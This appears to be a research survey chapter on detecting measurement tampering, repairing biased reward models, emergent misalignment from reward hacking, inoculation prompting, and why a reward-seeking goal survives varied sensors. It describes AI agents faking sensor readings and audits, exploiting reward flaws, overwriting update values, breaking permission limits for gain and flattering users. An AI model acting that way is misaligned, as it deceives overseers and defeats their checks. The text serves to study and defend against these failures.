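| The protector replaces the vault's shine function with one that always returns 5 | Shine |
| The protector inserts a rock as hard as a diamond | Hardness |
| The protector rewrites the vault's description so that it always lists a diamond | Description |
| The robber removes the diamond | None |

If the protector had left out the rock, the hardness measurement would have turned negative while the other two stayed positive. In this dataset, such a disagreement is a strong sign of tampering.

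A real positive can look just as unusual. In one example, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass, and the robber takes the glass instead of the diamond. A detector that flagged all unusual code would wrongly reject this example.

The researchers wrote 29 easy and 76 hard templates for these actions. The easy ones never produce a positive measurement when the diamond is gone, so the trusted examples use only those. The untrusted examples use both. The training data consist of 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted examples:

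| Set | Measurements | Diamond | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | All positive | Present | 2,500 |
| Trusted | All negative | Gone | 2,500 |
| Untrusted | All positive | Present | 8,000 |
| Untrusted | All positive | Gone | 2,000 |
| Untrusted | All negative | Gone | 7,000 |
| Untrusted | Mixed | Almost always gone | 3,000 |

Anyone who took three positive measurements as proof of a diamond would therefore be wrong in one untrusted case in five.

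In the second dataset, *generated stories*, GPT-4 writes a plan for an AI that must earn a certain profit. It then predicts what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, phoning the bank and examining the transactions. In some stories the AI plans to fake these checks instead of earning the money. GPT-4 also generates the label treated as true, so that label could be wrong.

*Text properties* is more contrived. Each example has a text and a list of conditions, and each condition that holds triggers some change to the text. The last condition triggers the addition of joyful expressions, confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film. The measurements check whether the rewritten text has features like these, and the outcome is whether the last condition held. Other conditions can produce a fake positive by triggering similar changes.

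In *function correctness*, the measurements are test results and the outcome is a correct program. For example, a function that should add two numbers might double the first one instead. It passes if the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

### How the detectors work

A detector gives each example a rating, and its score is the probability that a random real positive gets a higher rating than a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect detector scores 1, and a detector that tends to rate fakes higher scores below 0.5. Examples with a negative measurement are excluded from the score, because an AI that earns reward for good readings has little reason to produce them.

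Almost all the detectors start from a language model that the researchers trained to predict the measurements. Like the predictor in ARC's vault, such a model may have to determine whether the diamond is there. A *probe* is a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, meant to extract that answer. The researchers train the probe's weights and leave the model unchanged.

The technique that makes most direct use of disagreement is *probing for evidence of tampering*. On the diamond dataset, it has four steps:

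1. Label the 5,000 trusted examples as clean.
2. Label the 3,000 untrusted examples with mixed measurements as tampered.
3. Leave out the other 17,000 examples and train a probe to separate the two groups.
4. Use the probe to rate the untrusted examples in which all measurements are positive.

Roger and colleagues hoped that fooling two sensors would leave much the same traces in the model's calculations as fooling all three. They also tried adding the untrusted positives to the clean group, but this did not work. In the diamond dataset, it would mean labelling 2,000 fakes as clean.

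*Exclusion fine-tuning* also needs several measurements, but it retrains the whole model. The model keeps learning to predict each measurement in every example. It also learns to predict whether all of them are positive, but this part of the training leaves out the untrusted examples where they all are. Those examples would teach it that tampering with each of the three measurements separately also makes them all positive. Without them, the model might base that prediction mainly on its estimate of whether the diamond is there.

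Two other probes do not use disagreement. *Dirtiness probing* learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives, on the assumption that fakes look less like trusted examples than real positives do. *Probing after concept erasure* first removes the information about whether all measurements are positive. It takes the average internal numbers for untrusted positives, subtracts the average for untrusted negatives, and scales the result to a direction $n$ of length 1. Each example's internal numbers $z$ then become

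$$\pi(z) = z - \langle z, n \rangle\, n$$

where $\langle z, n \rangle$ measures how far $z$ extends in that direction. A new probe learns to separate trusted positives from trusted negatives using whatever remains. Since real and fake positives have the same measurements, a rule that distinguishes them has to use something else.

The researchers compared these techniques with simple baselines. For one, they trained a model on the trusted set alone, in the hope that it would learn about diamonds rather than measurements. For another, they used the measurement predictor unchanged, in case it was less confident about fake measurements. For a third, they trained an ordinary probe on the trusted set. They also trained probes and whole models with the true labels as an upper bound on performance.

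### Results on the four datasets

| Dataset | Against the simple baselines | Against the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Four techniques clearly better | Close, or not, depending on the passage |
| Generated stories | All three special probes better, with probing for evidence of tampering best | Well short of a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Text properties | Probing for evidence of tampering clearly better | Well short |
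| Function correctness | No technique significantly better | Large gap |

On the diamond dataset, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. A score of 0.93 means the detector ranks 93 in 100 pairs correctly. Roger and colleagues write in their discussion of the results that no technique came close to the ceiling on this dataset, but in their summary of the same results they describe four that did.

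The success of exclusion fine-tuning also supports its rationale less than it seems to. The rationale depends on learning the individual measurements in the untrusted positives, but a simpler version that left out those examples scored 0.90, so learning those measurements brought no benefit.

In generated stories, probes trained on the trusted set scored well below 0.5. They had learned a rule that was right in every trusted example but tended to score fakes higher than real positives in the untrusted set. Checking more trusted stories of the same type would not have revealed this flaw, because the measurements in all of them match the truth.

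Some of the diamond results are encouraging for designers who cannot list every fault. In each of eight versions of the dataset, the researchers held out a quarter of the hard templates from training. The detectors did about as well on examples that used only those templates. But the same people wrote all the templates, so a held-out one may resemble the rest more than an unexpected fault would. With smaller models, performance also depended heavily on which templates were held out.

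A practical detector needs a cut-off as well as a ranking. The researchers estimated one without true labels by treating the ratings of positive examples as two overlapping bell curves, one for fakes and one for real positives. They aimed to let 5 per cent of fakes through, and the two best probes let through 3.8 and 3.5 per cent. Ratings from real tampering may not separate so neatly into two groups.

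### What a disagreement means

Disagreement between sensors is useful only if honest behaviour rarely causes it. In the diamond dataset, a theft without tampering removes the shine, the hardness and the description together, so a mixed result suggests tampering. The same holds for most of the auditor's checks. But a wrong program often passes some tests and fails others without any tampering. Such programs make up 45 per cent of the untrusted examples in function correctness, and a probe that treats them as tampered learns mostly to detect ordinary bugs.

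This may partly explain why probing for evidence of tampering failed there, but it can't be the full explanation, because the other techniques failed too. The language model was also worse at predicting the test results than at predicting the vault's measurements. Roger and colleagues leave open whether their techniques are at fault or the dataset is too unlike real tampering.

In another experiment, the researchers added a note to each story stating whether the auditor's checks would be inconsistent and whether there would be evidence of tampering. With this note, the probe stopped working. The auditor would find evidence in every tampered example in the training data, so the probe could separate tampered from untampered examples just as well by learning "the auditor will find evidence" as by learning "somebody tampered". A probe that has learned this rates a fake positive as clean, because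 the auditor finds nothing in it.

The probe had come to resemble ARC's human simulator, which reports what people would conclude. Training a whole model from its pretrained state on the same two groups worked much better, with scores of 0.90 to 0.95 for some versions. Real plans do not come with such notes, but a capable predictor might infer on its own what an overseer would find, and the probe could then fail in the same way.

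Outsiders can also cause disagreements. Suppose hackers attack the cameras and the AI successfully defends them. The predictor may still register that evidence of tampering was likely, and the probe might flag the honest AI. Roger and colleagues expect their approach to have trouble with such cases, since it detects attempts at tampering rather than whether they succeeded.

### One cause that fools every sensor

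The best technique trains on cases of partial tampering, so it matters how often tampering is partial. Suppose a thief has an 80 per cent chance of fooling each of three sensors, independently of the others. In 1,000 thefts, he fools all three about 512 times and only one or two about 480 times. Developers can train a probe on those 480 cases and then use it to look for the other 512.

Now suppose that all three signals pass through one computer, and the thief takes control of it in 80 per cent of thefts. He fools all three sensors 800 times, which is more than before. He never fools only some of them, so there is no disagreement to learn from.

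A skilled thief leaves few disagreements between sensors, even when the sensors are independent. If he fools each of three sensors 99 per cent of the time, he fools all three in about 970 of 1,000 thefts, and only about 30 leave a disagreement. Training an AI on the measurements pushes it towards fooling every sensor, because a plan that fools only two gets less reward than one that fools three. Roger and colleagues foresee this shortage of disagreements and suggest two remedies. People could produce examples of partial tampering themselves, which is easier than fooling every sensor. Developers could also train a copy of the AI with a smaller penalty for inconsistent measurements, preferably in a setting where tampering does little harm.

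Both suggestions vary the sensors by breaking some while others still work. This helps if tampering with all the sensors combines the same steps as tampering with some of them. In the text properties dataset, for example, a fake needs three separate changes, one for each measurement. Roger and colleagues are more confident about such cases than about tampering that interferes with all measurements at once. The diamond dataset contains some actions of that second kind, such as replacing Python's print function, which all three measurements use. Its average scores combine these with fakes built from separate steps, so we can't tell from them how well the detectors handle a single change that affects every measurement.

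Adding sensors of the same type can make it more likely that a common cause fools them all. Suppose faking one camera's picture takes 10 steps and making a glass copy of the diamond takes 40. In a vault with three cameras, an AI that prefers short plans will fake the pictures, which takes 30 steps. With five cameras, faking the pictures would take 50 steps, so the AI will make the copy, which fools every camera. The designers then lose the chance to learn from cases where only some of the cameras are fooled.

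*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) describes another way to recognize a false reading in a system of linked variables. A fault in a readout changes only that readout, while a real change can also affect whatever depends on the variable. If somebody removes the diamond, the load on the floor changes too, but if the camera freezes, only the picture changes. The paper's model treats faults as independent, which is reasonable for worn-out parts but not for an intruder who alters all the readings to match.

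### Finding the difference without disagreement

A later method can work even when all the sensors agree. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases where two concepts match perfectly in all the labelled data. In the trusted set, "the measurements are positive" and "the diamond is there" are always true or false together, so the labels cannot determine which of them a classifier learns. Invariant risk minimization cannot help here because the data lack the variation it relies on.

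Their method, ACE, trains several classifiers at once and tries to make each learn a different concept. All of them have to give the right answers on the labelled data. On unlabelled data, ACE finds the inputs where they already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently there. With two classifiers, it does this by adding

$$\frac{1}{k_{01}}\sum_{i \in T_{01}}\big[\ell(0 \mid x_i, \theta_1) + \ell(1 \mid x_i, \theta_2)\big] + \frac{1}{k_{10}}\sum_{j \in T_{10}}\big[\ell(1 \mid x_j, \theta_1) + \ell(0 \mid x_j, \theta_2)\big]$$

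to the ordinary training loss. Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the classifiers' weights, and $\ell$ is the penalty for giving an input $x$ a low probability of the stated answer. $T_{01}$ contains the $k_{01}$ inputs on which the first classifier is most likely to answer 0 and the second 1, and $T_{10}$ contains the $k_{10}$ inputs with the opposite pattern.

The designer chooses the number of inputs by setting a minimum share of them on which the concepts should differ. In the diamond dataset, the measurements and the diamond's actual presence differ in at least the 10 per cent of untrusted examples that are fakes. A minimum of 10 per cent would suit this dataset, while a much higher one would force the classifiers to disagree on examples where the concepts agree. In tests on image and text datasets, ACE did badly when the true share was below the assumed minimum. Two older methods were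 also sensitive to the share, each doing best at a particular value.

Daniels and colleagues report competitive results on the tampering benchmark without using any measurements from the untrusted set. ACE could therefore work in principle even when a single cause makes every sensor give a false reading, provided that the network can distinguish such cases from others. Someone must then identify which classifier tracks the diamond. Daniels and colleagues suggest using a small number of true labels from the new data, but the untrusted set has no such labels. Without them, designers could still inspect cases where the classifiers disagree.

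The Redwood researchers remain hopeful about exploiting the structure of the measurements. In *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, they consider tampering detection more likely to succeed than work on the wider problem of training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, although solving the wider problem would be more valuable. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, which tested related detectors on other tasks, is more cautious. It suggests that such techniques may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses probably require better detection and better ways to evaluate it.

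### When an AI trains against the detector

The tampering in all four datasets was determined before anyone built a detector. The language models read about the tampering but did not carry it out, and they had no incentive to hide it. Roger and colleagues call this a central limitation. They expect their techniques to fail seriously in some important cases, and suggest training agents that have an incentive to avoid the detector. The published scores may also be slightly too high, because the researchers used true labels to choose which techniques to present in the main text.

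In one proposed use, a developer filters an AI's training data with a detector. The AI acts, the detector rates each action that produced good measurements, and the developer withholds reward from the most suspicious ones. Some tampering can get through at first, as long as its share keeps falling.

With the diamond dataset's proportions, a detector that lets through 5 per cent of fakes would reduce their number from 2,000 to 100. Even if it also rejected a third of the 8,000 real positives, fakes would make up less than 2 per cent of the rewarded cases instead of 20. But training on those 100 undetected fakes would make the AI more likely to produce others like them. If the AI can produce them easily, their share may rise again in the next round even as the detector's ratings improve. We therefore can't tell from a detector's score on fixed data whether honest work or undetected tampering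 would grow faster.

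## Reward models and language models trained across varied conditions

When the measurement is a reward model's score, developers can also try to repair it, which a tampering detector does not do. The adversarial search described earlier does this by looking for individual bad answers that score highly. The methods in this section build pairs of answers or prompts in which a feature such as length varies while the quality of the answer stays the same, or the reverse.

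### Why length, format and flattery raise the score

To train a reward model, developers show people a prompt $x$ with two answers and record which answer they prefer. Most reward models give each answer a score $r(x,y)$ and treat the difference between two scores as a prediction of the choice:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

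The recorded choices do not include people's reasons. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if the preferred answer is longer in 80 per cent of the comparisons, a reward model can be right 80 per cent of the time by counting words. In their own data, a standard collection of 700,000 comparisons, the preferred answer was longer about 60 per cent of the time. They also show that if a feature such as length always rose and fell with quality, nobody could tell from the comparisons whether people wanted the feature or the quality. The coloured digits would pose the same problem if colour and shape always matched.

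Flattery works in a similar way. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where the user suggested an answer. The suggestion overturned 12 to 87 per cent of the judgements that the models otherwise got right, depending on the model and the type of question. A language model trained on such scores gets more reward by agreeing with its users.

### Re-pairing answers across prompts

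Liu and colleagues train their robust reward model (RRM) on extra comparisons made by shuffling the existing ones. They take three prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and pair the six answers in all 15 possible ways under the first prompt. One pair is the original comparison. In eight pairs, only one answer belongs to the prompt, and that answer is labeled the winner. In the other six, neither answer belongs to the prompt, so the pair is labeled a tie.

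Suppose people preferred an answer about boiling eggs that used bold type to one in plain type. Re-pairing it with a question about Australia gives comparisons like these:

| Prompt | Answer A | Answer B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg? | Egg answer, bold | Egg answer, plain | A wins (original) |
| What is the capital of Australia? | "Canberra", plain | Egg answer, bold | A wins |
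| What is the capital of Australia? | Egg answer, bold | Egg answer, plain | Tie |

As an invented example, suppose 80 per cent of preferred answers and 20 per cent of rejected ones use bold type, independently of each other. When only one answer in an original comparison is bold, it wins 94 per cent of the time. Bold type is equally common among winners and losers in the eight new pairs with a winner, so the bold answer's share of wins falls to 56 per cent across the original pair and these eight together. The ties do not favour bold type.

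The method treats any feature of an answer that does not depend on the prompt as an artefact, so nobody has to identify bold type as the problem. But flattery often does depend on the prompt, because whether an answer endorses the user's opinion depends on what that opinion is. In the re-paired comparisons, the endorsing answer is usually also the one on the right topic, so it wins. Re-pairing may therefore leave this kind of flattery unchanged or even reinforce it.

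Most of the new comparisons are easy, because an answer about eggs clearly doesn't answer a question about Australia. Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Together with the original comparisons, these made a total of 2.4 million.

On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs where one is known to be better, accuracy rose from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent. It rose most on difficult chat questions, from 51.5 to 65.6 per cent, but fell on reasoning, from 94.6 to 90.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues suspect that artefacts matter less in mathematics and code.

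They also trained language models with each reward model, using DPO, which learns from the best and worst of several sampled answers. A judge compared the models' answers with GPT-4's, correcting for length. With RRM in place of the ordinary reward model, the win rate rose from 33.5 to 52.5 per cent, and the average answer shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. Much of this gain may come from length alone. ODIN, an older method that separates only length from quality, reached 48.3 per cent and did slightly better than RRM on another chat benchmark. RRM also trained on more than three times as many comparisons as the ordinary reward model, so balancing the artefacts does not explain the whole gain.

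Liu and colleagues ran a cleaner test by planting an artefact. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a tenth of the preferred answers and trained both reward models on the altered data. Each model then picked the best of 8 or 64 candidates, some of which began with the phrase. RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the other model did. However, re-pairing should balance this kind of feature, because the phrase is unrelated to the prompt.

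### Editing quality instead of style

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method in which a language model first lists the attributes that make an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy or relevance. The model then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of these attributes, changing as little else as possible.

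For example, the language model might take a correct explanation of why the sky is blue and replace the scattering of light with a reflection of the sea, keeping the tone and layout. The reward model learns that the original is better, but the false version may also be shorter, so the reward model could learn that longer answers are better. Crome therefore presents the same two answers again under an unrelated question, such as how to change a bicycle tyre, and labels them a tie. The loss for a tie is smallest when both answers get the same score, so the longer answer should not score higher under the unrelated question.

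The table shows the percentage accuracy on RewardBench of reward models that compare two answers directly. All of them are built on the same 9-billion-parameter language model.

| Method | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 81.2 |
| RRM | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 82.5 |
| Crome | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 87.8 |

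Crome averaged 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM in all six combinations of language model and reward-model type, but it did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions in three of them.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested features that nobody had listed for training. reWordBench applies 23 changes that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases, odd punctuation and irrelevant text or code. When all three methods used the same 9-billion-parameter model, Crome was more accurate than the other two on 21 of the changes. Its accuracy still fell by about 20 per cent from the unaltered benchmark, while RRM's fell by about 22 per cent. Crome makes a reward model better at ignoring unforeseen features, but much of the weakness remains.

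One possible reason is that the reward model learns from these ties only that style does not matter when neither answer addresses the question, and it has to generalize this to good answers. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties between good answers, rewriting the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one. That version did best on reWordBench, although ties from unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. The rewriting is imperfect because changing the style can alter the content.

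The evidence about behaviour comes from using each reward model to choose the best of 32 candidate answers. GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 45 per cent of cases and the ordinary model's in 22 per cent, with ties in the rest. This puts less optimisation pressure on a reward model than training a language model on its scores for thousands of steps.

### Rewritten answers and matched prompts

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use rewritten answers to decide how much each comparison should count. Simple rules strip the preferred answer of surface features such as formatting, wordiness and stock phrases. If the reward model's verdict depends heavily on what the rules removed, the comparison gets less weight:

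$$w = \max(0.1,\ 1 - s)$$

Here $s$ is the average change in the preferred answer's lead, plus a penalty whenever the lead turns negative. If the preferred answer leads by 1 point and still leads by 0.7 without its formatting, the weight is 0.7. If it instead falls behind by 0.2, the weight is the minimum, 0.1.

On the hard part of RM-Bench, where style tends to favour the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 50.0 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model. These are clear gains, but random guessing between two answers would also score 50 per cent. Computing the weights only once, before training, made the smaller model worse than ordinary training did, presumably because the model had not yet learned the shortcuts that the weights were meant to counter.

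Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to the language model itself in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender of a person. They trained a small language model to give equally good answers to both prompts in a pair when race or gender should make no difference to the answer. Ordinary training on a reward model's scores made the answers more helpful, but also made them differ more by race and gender.

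The reward model was part of the cause. It scored the same answer higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. Comparing each group's average score under its own prompt would confuse this bias with a real difference between the answers. The most successful of the four methods therefore scores both sets of answers under one prompt. Suppose the answers to a woman's question average 5.0 under her prompt. The answers to a man's question are reworded to refer to a woman, and they average 5.4 under the same prompt. The gap of 0.4 must come from the answers, and training penalizes it.

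All four methods slowed the growth of the bias, but none prevented it. One, which matched the model's word-by-word predictions for the two prompts, did well on multiple-choice fairness tests but much worse when judges read full answers.

### Bias that moves elsewhere

Suppressing one feature of a language model's answers can push the model towards another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a reward model's score minus a penalty for length. At the highest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (short pieces of text), as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on trivia questions answered in its own words fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. A likely reason is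 that hedging takes words, and reward models score confident answers highly.

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test and the length would have judged the repair a success. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a repair removed a bias or moved it. This holds even if the test includes the true quality of every answer, because the outcome depends on which answers the language model later produces. They recommend using the repaired reward model to train a language model or select its answers, then tracking other features, including at least length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved.

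The experiment used a plain penalty, so it does not show that re-paired or edited comparisons have the same side effect. RRM and Crome also target many features at once, which should leave fewer other features for the bias to shift to. Repairs aimed at one feature can have inconsistent effects even before a language model is trained with the repaired reward model. *One Bias After Another* removed the direction for agreeing with the user from each reward model's internal numbers. This cut the share of overturned judgements from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent in one model on one set of questions, but raised it from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent in another model on a different set.

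### Naming a feature, changing it and judging the answer

Each of these methods requires someone to decide what should count. DynaCF needs a list of surface features, and Demir and colleagues had to decide when race or gender is relevant. Crome needs a list of good qualities instead, and RRM assumes that whatever is independent of the prompt is irrelevant. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) similarly separates quality from features such as length and style within the reward model.

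Automatic searches can help find the features. *UNMASK* (2026) looked for telltale patterns in six groups of human preference comparisons and, without being given any hints, rediscovered known ones, including length, formatting and apologetic refusals. In one group, none of the 95 candidate patterns held up, which could mean either that the group was free of shortcuts or that it had some the search's vocabulary could not express.

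The feature must also be one that can be changed without affecting the answer's quality. Removing bold type rarely harms an answer, but shortening one may remove something the user needed. Liu, Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their rules sometimes alter useful content and sometimes leave part of the shortcut in place.

Judging quality is the hardest requirement to do without. A developer can know that two answers are equally good without knowing how good they are. For example, rewording the comments in a long program doesn't change whether it is correct, so the reward model can learn to ignore comments even if nobody can check the program. But it still has to learn what to look at instead from comparisons that people, or a language model, judged correctly. If the program misled them, teaching the reward model to ignore comments does not correct their judgments. In the vault example,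 this would be like teaching a judge to ignore the camera's angle when nobody knows whether the diamond is there.

### Safety training on chats and on other tasks

A correct reward can also cover too few kinds of task. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied this at the AI company Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained models with the kind of reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses for its own models. The models reasoned before each answer, and the grader saw only the answer. The models learned *reward hacking*, which means earning reward through a flaw in how the training process computes it. They then misbehaved in other ways, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

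Later safety training made the models behave well on prompts like those used in that training, but Lamparth and colleagues cite the study as a case where misbehaviour persisted on agentic tasks, in which a model carries out actions instead of chatting. If all the safety training consists of chats, a model that behaves well only in chats earns the same reward as one that also behaves well on agentic tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that more diverse safety training helped.

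In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) reproduced the pattern on a smaller scale. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it misbehave widely, and then trained it on 10,000 harmless chats. After that, it gave almost no bad answers to ordinary questions. When they told it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the code training, the rate of bad answers was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41 per cent.

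Mixing the two kinds of data from the start hid the problem more thoroughly. After training on 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent chats, GPT-4o gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions and to 25 per cent of those with the formatting instruction. The problem also appeared when the two kinds of data were closely matched. After training on recipes that contained poison only if they contained fish, GPT-4o always answered a question about being bored on a road trip harmlessly, but gave bad answers to 8.7 per cent of requests about a fishing trip. Variety in the data therefore does not help much if a visible cue, such as fish, separates the conditions that reward good behaviour from those that reward bad behaviour, because the model can learn a rule for each.

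How far safety training carries over to new tasks remains uncertain. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), a model trained to respect limits on its permissions in one type of task had no violations in 48 attempts at that type. On another type, which its training had excluded, it broke the limits for gain in 27.4 per cent of 62 runs, compared with 45.2 per cent for a model trained only to complete the first type of task. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) offers an explanation. What counts as safe depends on the task in a complicated way, so a safe teacher is harder to imitate on new tasks than an unsafe one, even when both are equally easy to imitate on the training tasks. If so, more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough.

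### Inoculation prompting

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that *inoculation prompting* greatly reduced emergent misalignment. Two groups proposed this technique in 2025, according to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). Developers add a sentence to the training prompts that permits or requests the bad behaviour, such as a statement that reward hacking is fine in this task, and leave it out when people use the model. The reward stays faulty, but a model that hacks because the prompt allows it is following instructions, so training is less likely to change how it behaves elsewhere. In the vault example, the designers would still reward the picture on some nights, but on those nights they would tell the agent that only the picture counts.

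In a test reported in *Countdown-Code* (2026), two language models exploited a loophole in nearly 100 per cent of cases when the prompt contained the added sentence, and almost never once the researchers removed it.

The division can also fail unexpectedly. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while instructing it to be a malicious, evil assistant. The trained model behaved well without any instruction, but misbehaved when given harmless ones, such as to be a truthful assistant or a direct and honest one. In another experiment, training without a special instruction led the model to identify as Hitler in 31 per cent of its answers to a question about its name. Adding an instruction during training to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing nearly eliminated this in most training runs. Giving the trained model the same instruction brought the rate close to 100 per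 cent, and telling it *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

These models learned from examples that were written by other systems or people and contained no reasoning. Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts, which may make inoculation safer. When GPT-4.1 trained on false trivia answers it had written itself, harmless and opposite instructions no longer caused misbehaviour. Repeating the exact training instruction still produced bad answers 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on another model's answers. Including reasoning in the training examples also reduced the problem without eliminating it. Training on a model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably but did not help Qwen3-32B. Developers would therefore have to test each model separately, using both ordinary prompts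 and prompts that resemble its training.

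## Why varying sensors leaves the reward signal as a possible goal

Inoculation prompting responds to a faulty reward. But even if the reward is always right, the AI could still learn one wrong goal, which is to pursue the reward itself. In the vault example, this was goal C, that the recorded reward is high. Goal A was that the diamond is in the vault, and goal B was that the camera shows a diamond.

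Højmark and colleagues doubt that adding training inputs on which a stand-in goal fails will work against a system that pursues its grader's approval, because such a system will also earn high reward on the new inputs if it predicts the grader correctly.

### Scoring goal C

Let $e$ be a training environment and $s$ the state of the world. The agent sees $m_e(s)$, and the training process records the reward $r = g_e(s)$. Designers who vary the sensors choose a different function $m_e$ for each environment. Training looks for a policy $\pi$ with a high average reward:

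$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{e,\pi}\Big[\sum_t g_e(s_t)\Big]$$

The sensors limit what a policy can respond to, so a bad camera may lower the best achievable $J$. But the sum itself contains $g_e$ and not $m_e$. An agent with goal C chooses, from all the policies that the sensors allow, one with the highest $J$. It follows that

$$J(\pi_C) \ge J(\pi_A) \quad \text{for every choice of } m_e.$$

This assumes that the agent with goal C knows how its actions affect the reward, just as the agent with goal A knows how its actions affect the diamond. If the reward is 1 exactly when the diamond is there, both agents maximize the same quantity and score equally. An agent with goal B maximizes the number of nights on which $m_e(s)$ shows a diamond, and designers can make that number differ from $J$.

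The table gives scores over 100 nights when the hand check determines the reward and the agent recognizes every frozen camera.

| Nights with a frozen camera | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 60 | 100 | 40 | 100 |

Adding more columns of faults would not lower the last score, because a distinguishing level for goal C would have to be a night on which the policy that earns the most reward earns less than another policy, which is a contradiction.

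Designers could add a decoy, such as a screen in the vault that displays the agent's score but on 20 nights displays 1 whatever happens. An agent that wants a high number on the screen stays idle on those nights and scores 80, so training discourages that goal. It does not discourage the goal of raising the number that the training process uses to compute its updates. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen describes an agent with this goal, which would overwrite the number used in the update even if the logged reward stayed low. Between the diamond and the update there may be a hand, a written note, a log file and a variable in a program. Designers can make any of these differ from the reward except the last, because whatever value it holds is the reward.

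### When the reward comes from a sensor

So far the reward has come from the hand check. Now suppose it comes from the camera, which goes dark on 10 of the 100 nights and freezes on a picture of the diamond on another 10. The picture then determines the reward, so goals B and C coincide.

If the faults occur whatever the agent does, they only add noise. Let $p_1$ be the chance that the camera shows a diamond when there is one and $p_0$ the chance that it shows one when there is none. The average reward for a night is

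$$p_0 + (p_1 - p_0)\,P(\text{diamond}).$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.9 and $p_0$ is 0.1, so an agent that guards every night earns 90 and one that never guards earns 10. An agent with goal A guards every night. An agent with goal B that recognizes the faults stays idle on the 20 bad nights and also earns 90, because guarding on those nights would not have changed the picture. The faults make training slower and less certain, but both goals still earn the same reward. This changes if the camera sometimes reads backwards, so that an empty vault produces a picture of a diamond. An agent with goal B that can tell which nights these are lets the thief in on them and earns more than an agent with goal A.

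If an agent can cause a sensor fault that raises its reward, training favours goal B once some agent tries it. Suppose an agent discovers that it can feed a recording of the diamond into the camera's cable. On the 10 dark nights, the recording earns a reward of 1 where guarding earns 0. Agents with either goal score 90 until one of them tries the cable. After that, an agent with goal B scores 100 and an agent with goal A still scores 90. The agent with goal B could also use the recording on the other 90 nights and stop guarding altogether without losing any reward.

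With a perfect camera, tampering would have gained nothing, since honest guarding already earned 100. The designers made tampering increase the reward on some nights by breaking the sensor that supplies it. They therefore need to keep the sensors they vary separate from the ones that determine the reward.

The same asymmetry holds for the hand check. If the person who checks in the morning makes mistakes that an agent can learn to exploit, an agent with goal C earns more reward than one with goal A, and no mistake can make the agent with goal C earn less. ARC's human simulator has a similar advantage over an honest reporter whenever people's training answers contain errors.

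### An invariance test applied to the reward

Invariance training favours features whose relation to the training target is the same in every environment, and no feature meets that condition better than the target itself. In the coloured-digit test a quarter of the labels were wrong, so a rule based on shape could be right at most 75 per cent of the time. If the network could also read the file in which the experimenters stored the labels, copying them would be right every time in both environments. With squared error, the copying rule would have zero error and zero gradient in each, so its IRMv1 loss would be the lowest possible for any penalty weight, and IRM would select it over the rule based on shape.

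An unreliable checker makes the diamond an even worse predictor of reward compared with the record. When a diamond is present, the morning check might find it 95 per cent of the time in one vault and 80 per cent of the time in another. The relation between the diamond and the recorded reward would then differ between the vaults, so an invariance test would reject the diamond as a predictor and keep the record.

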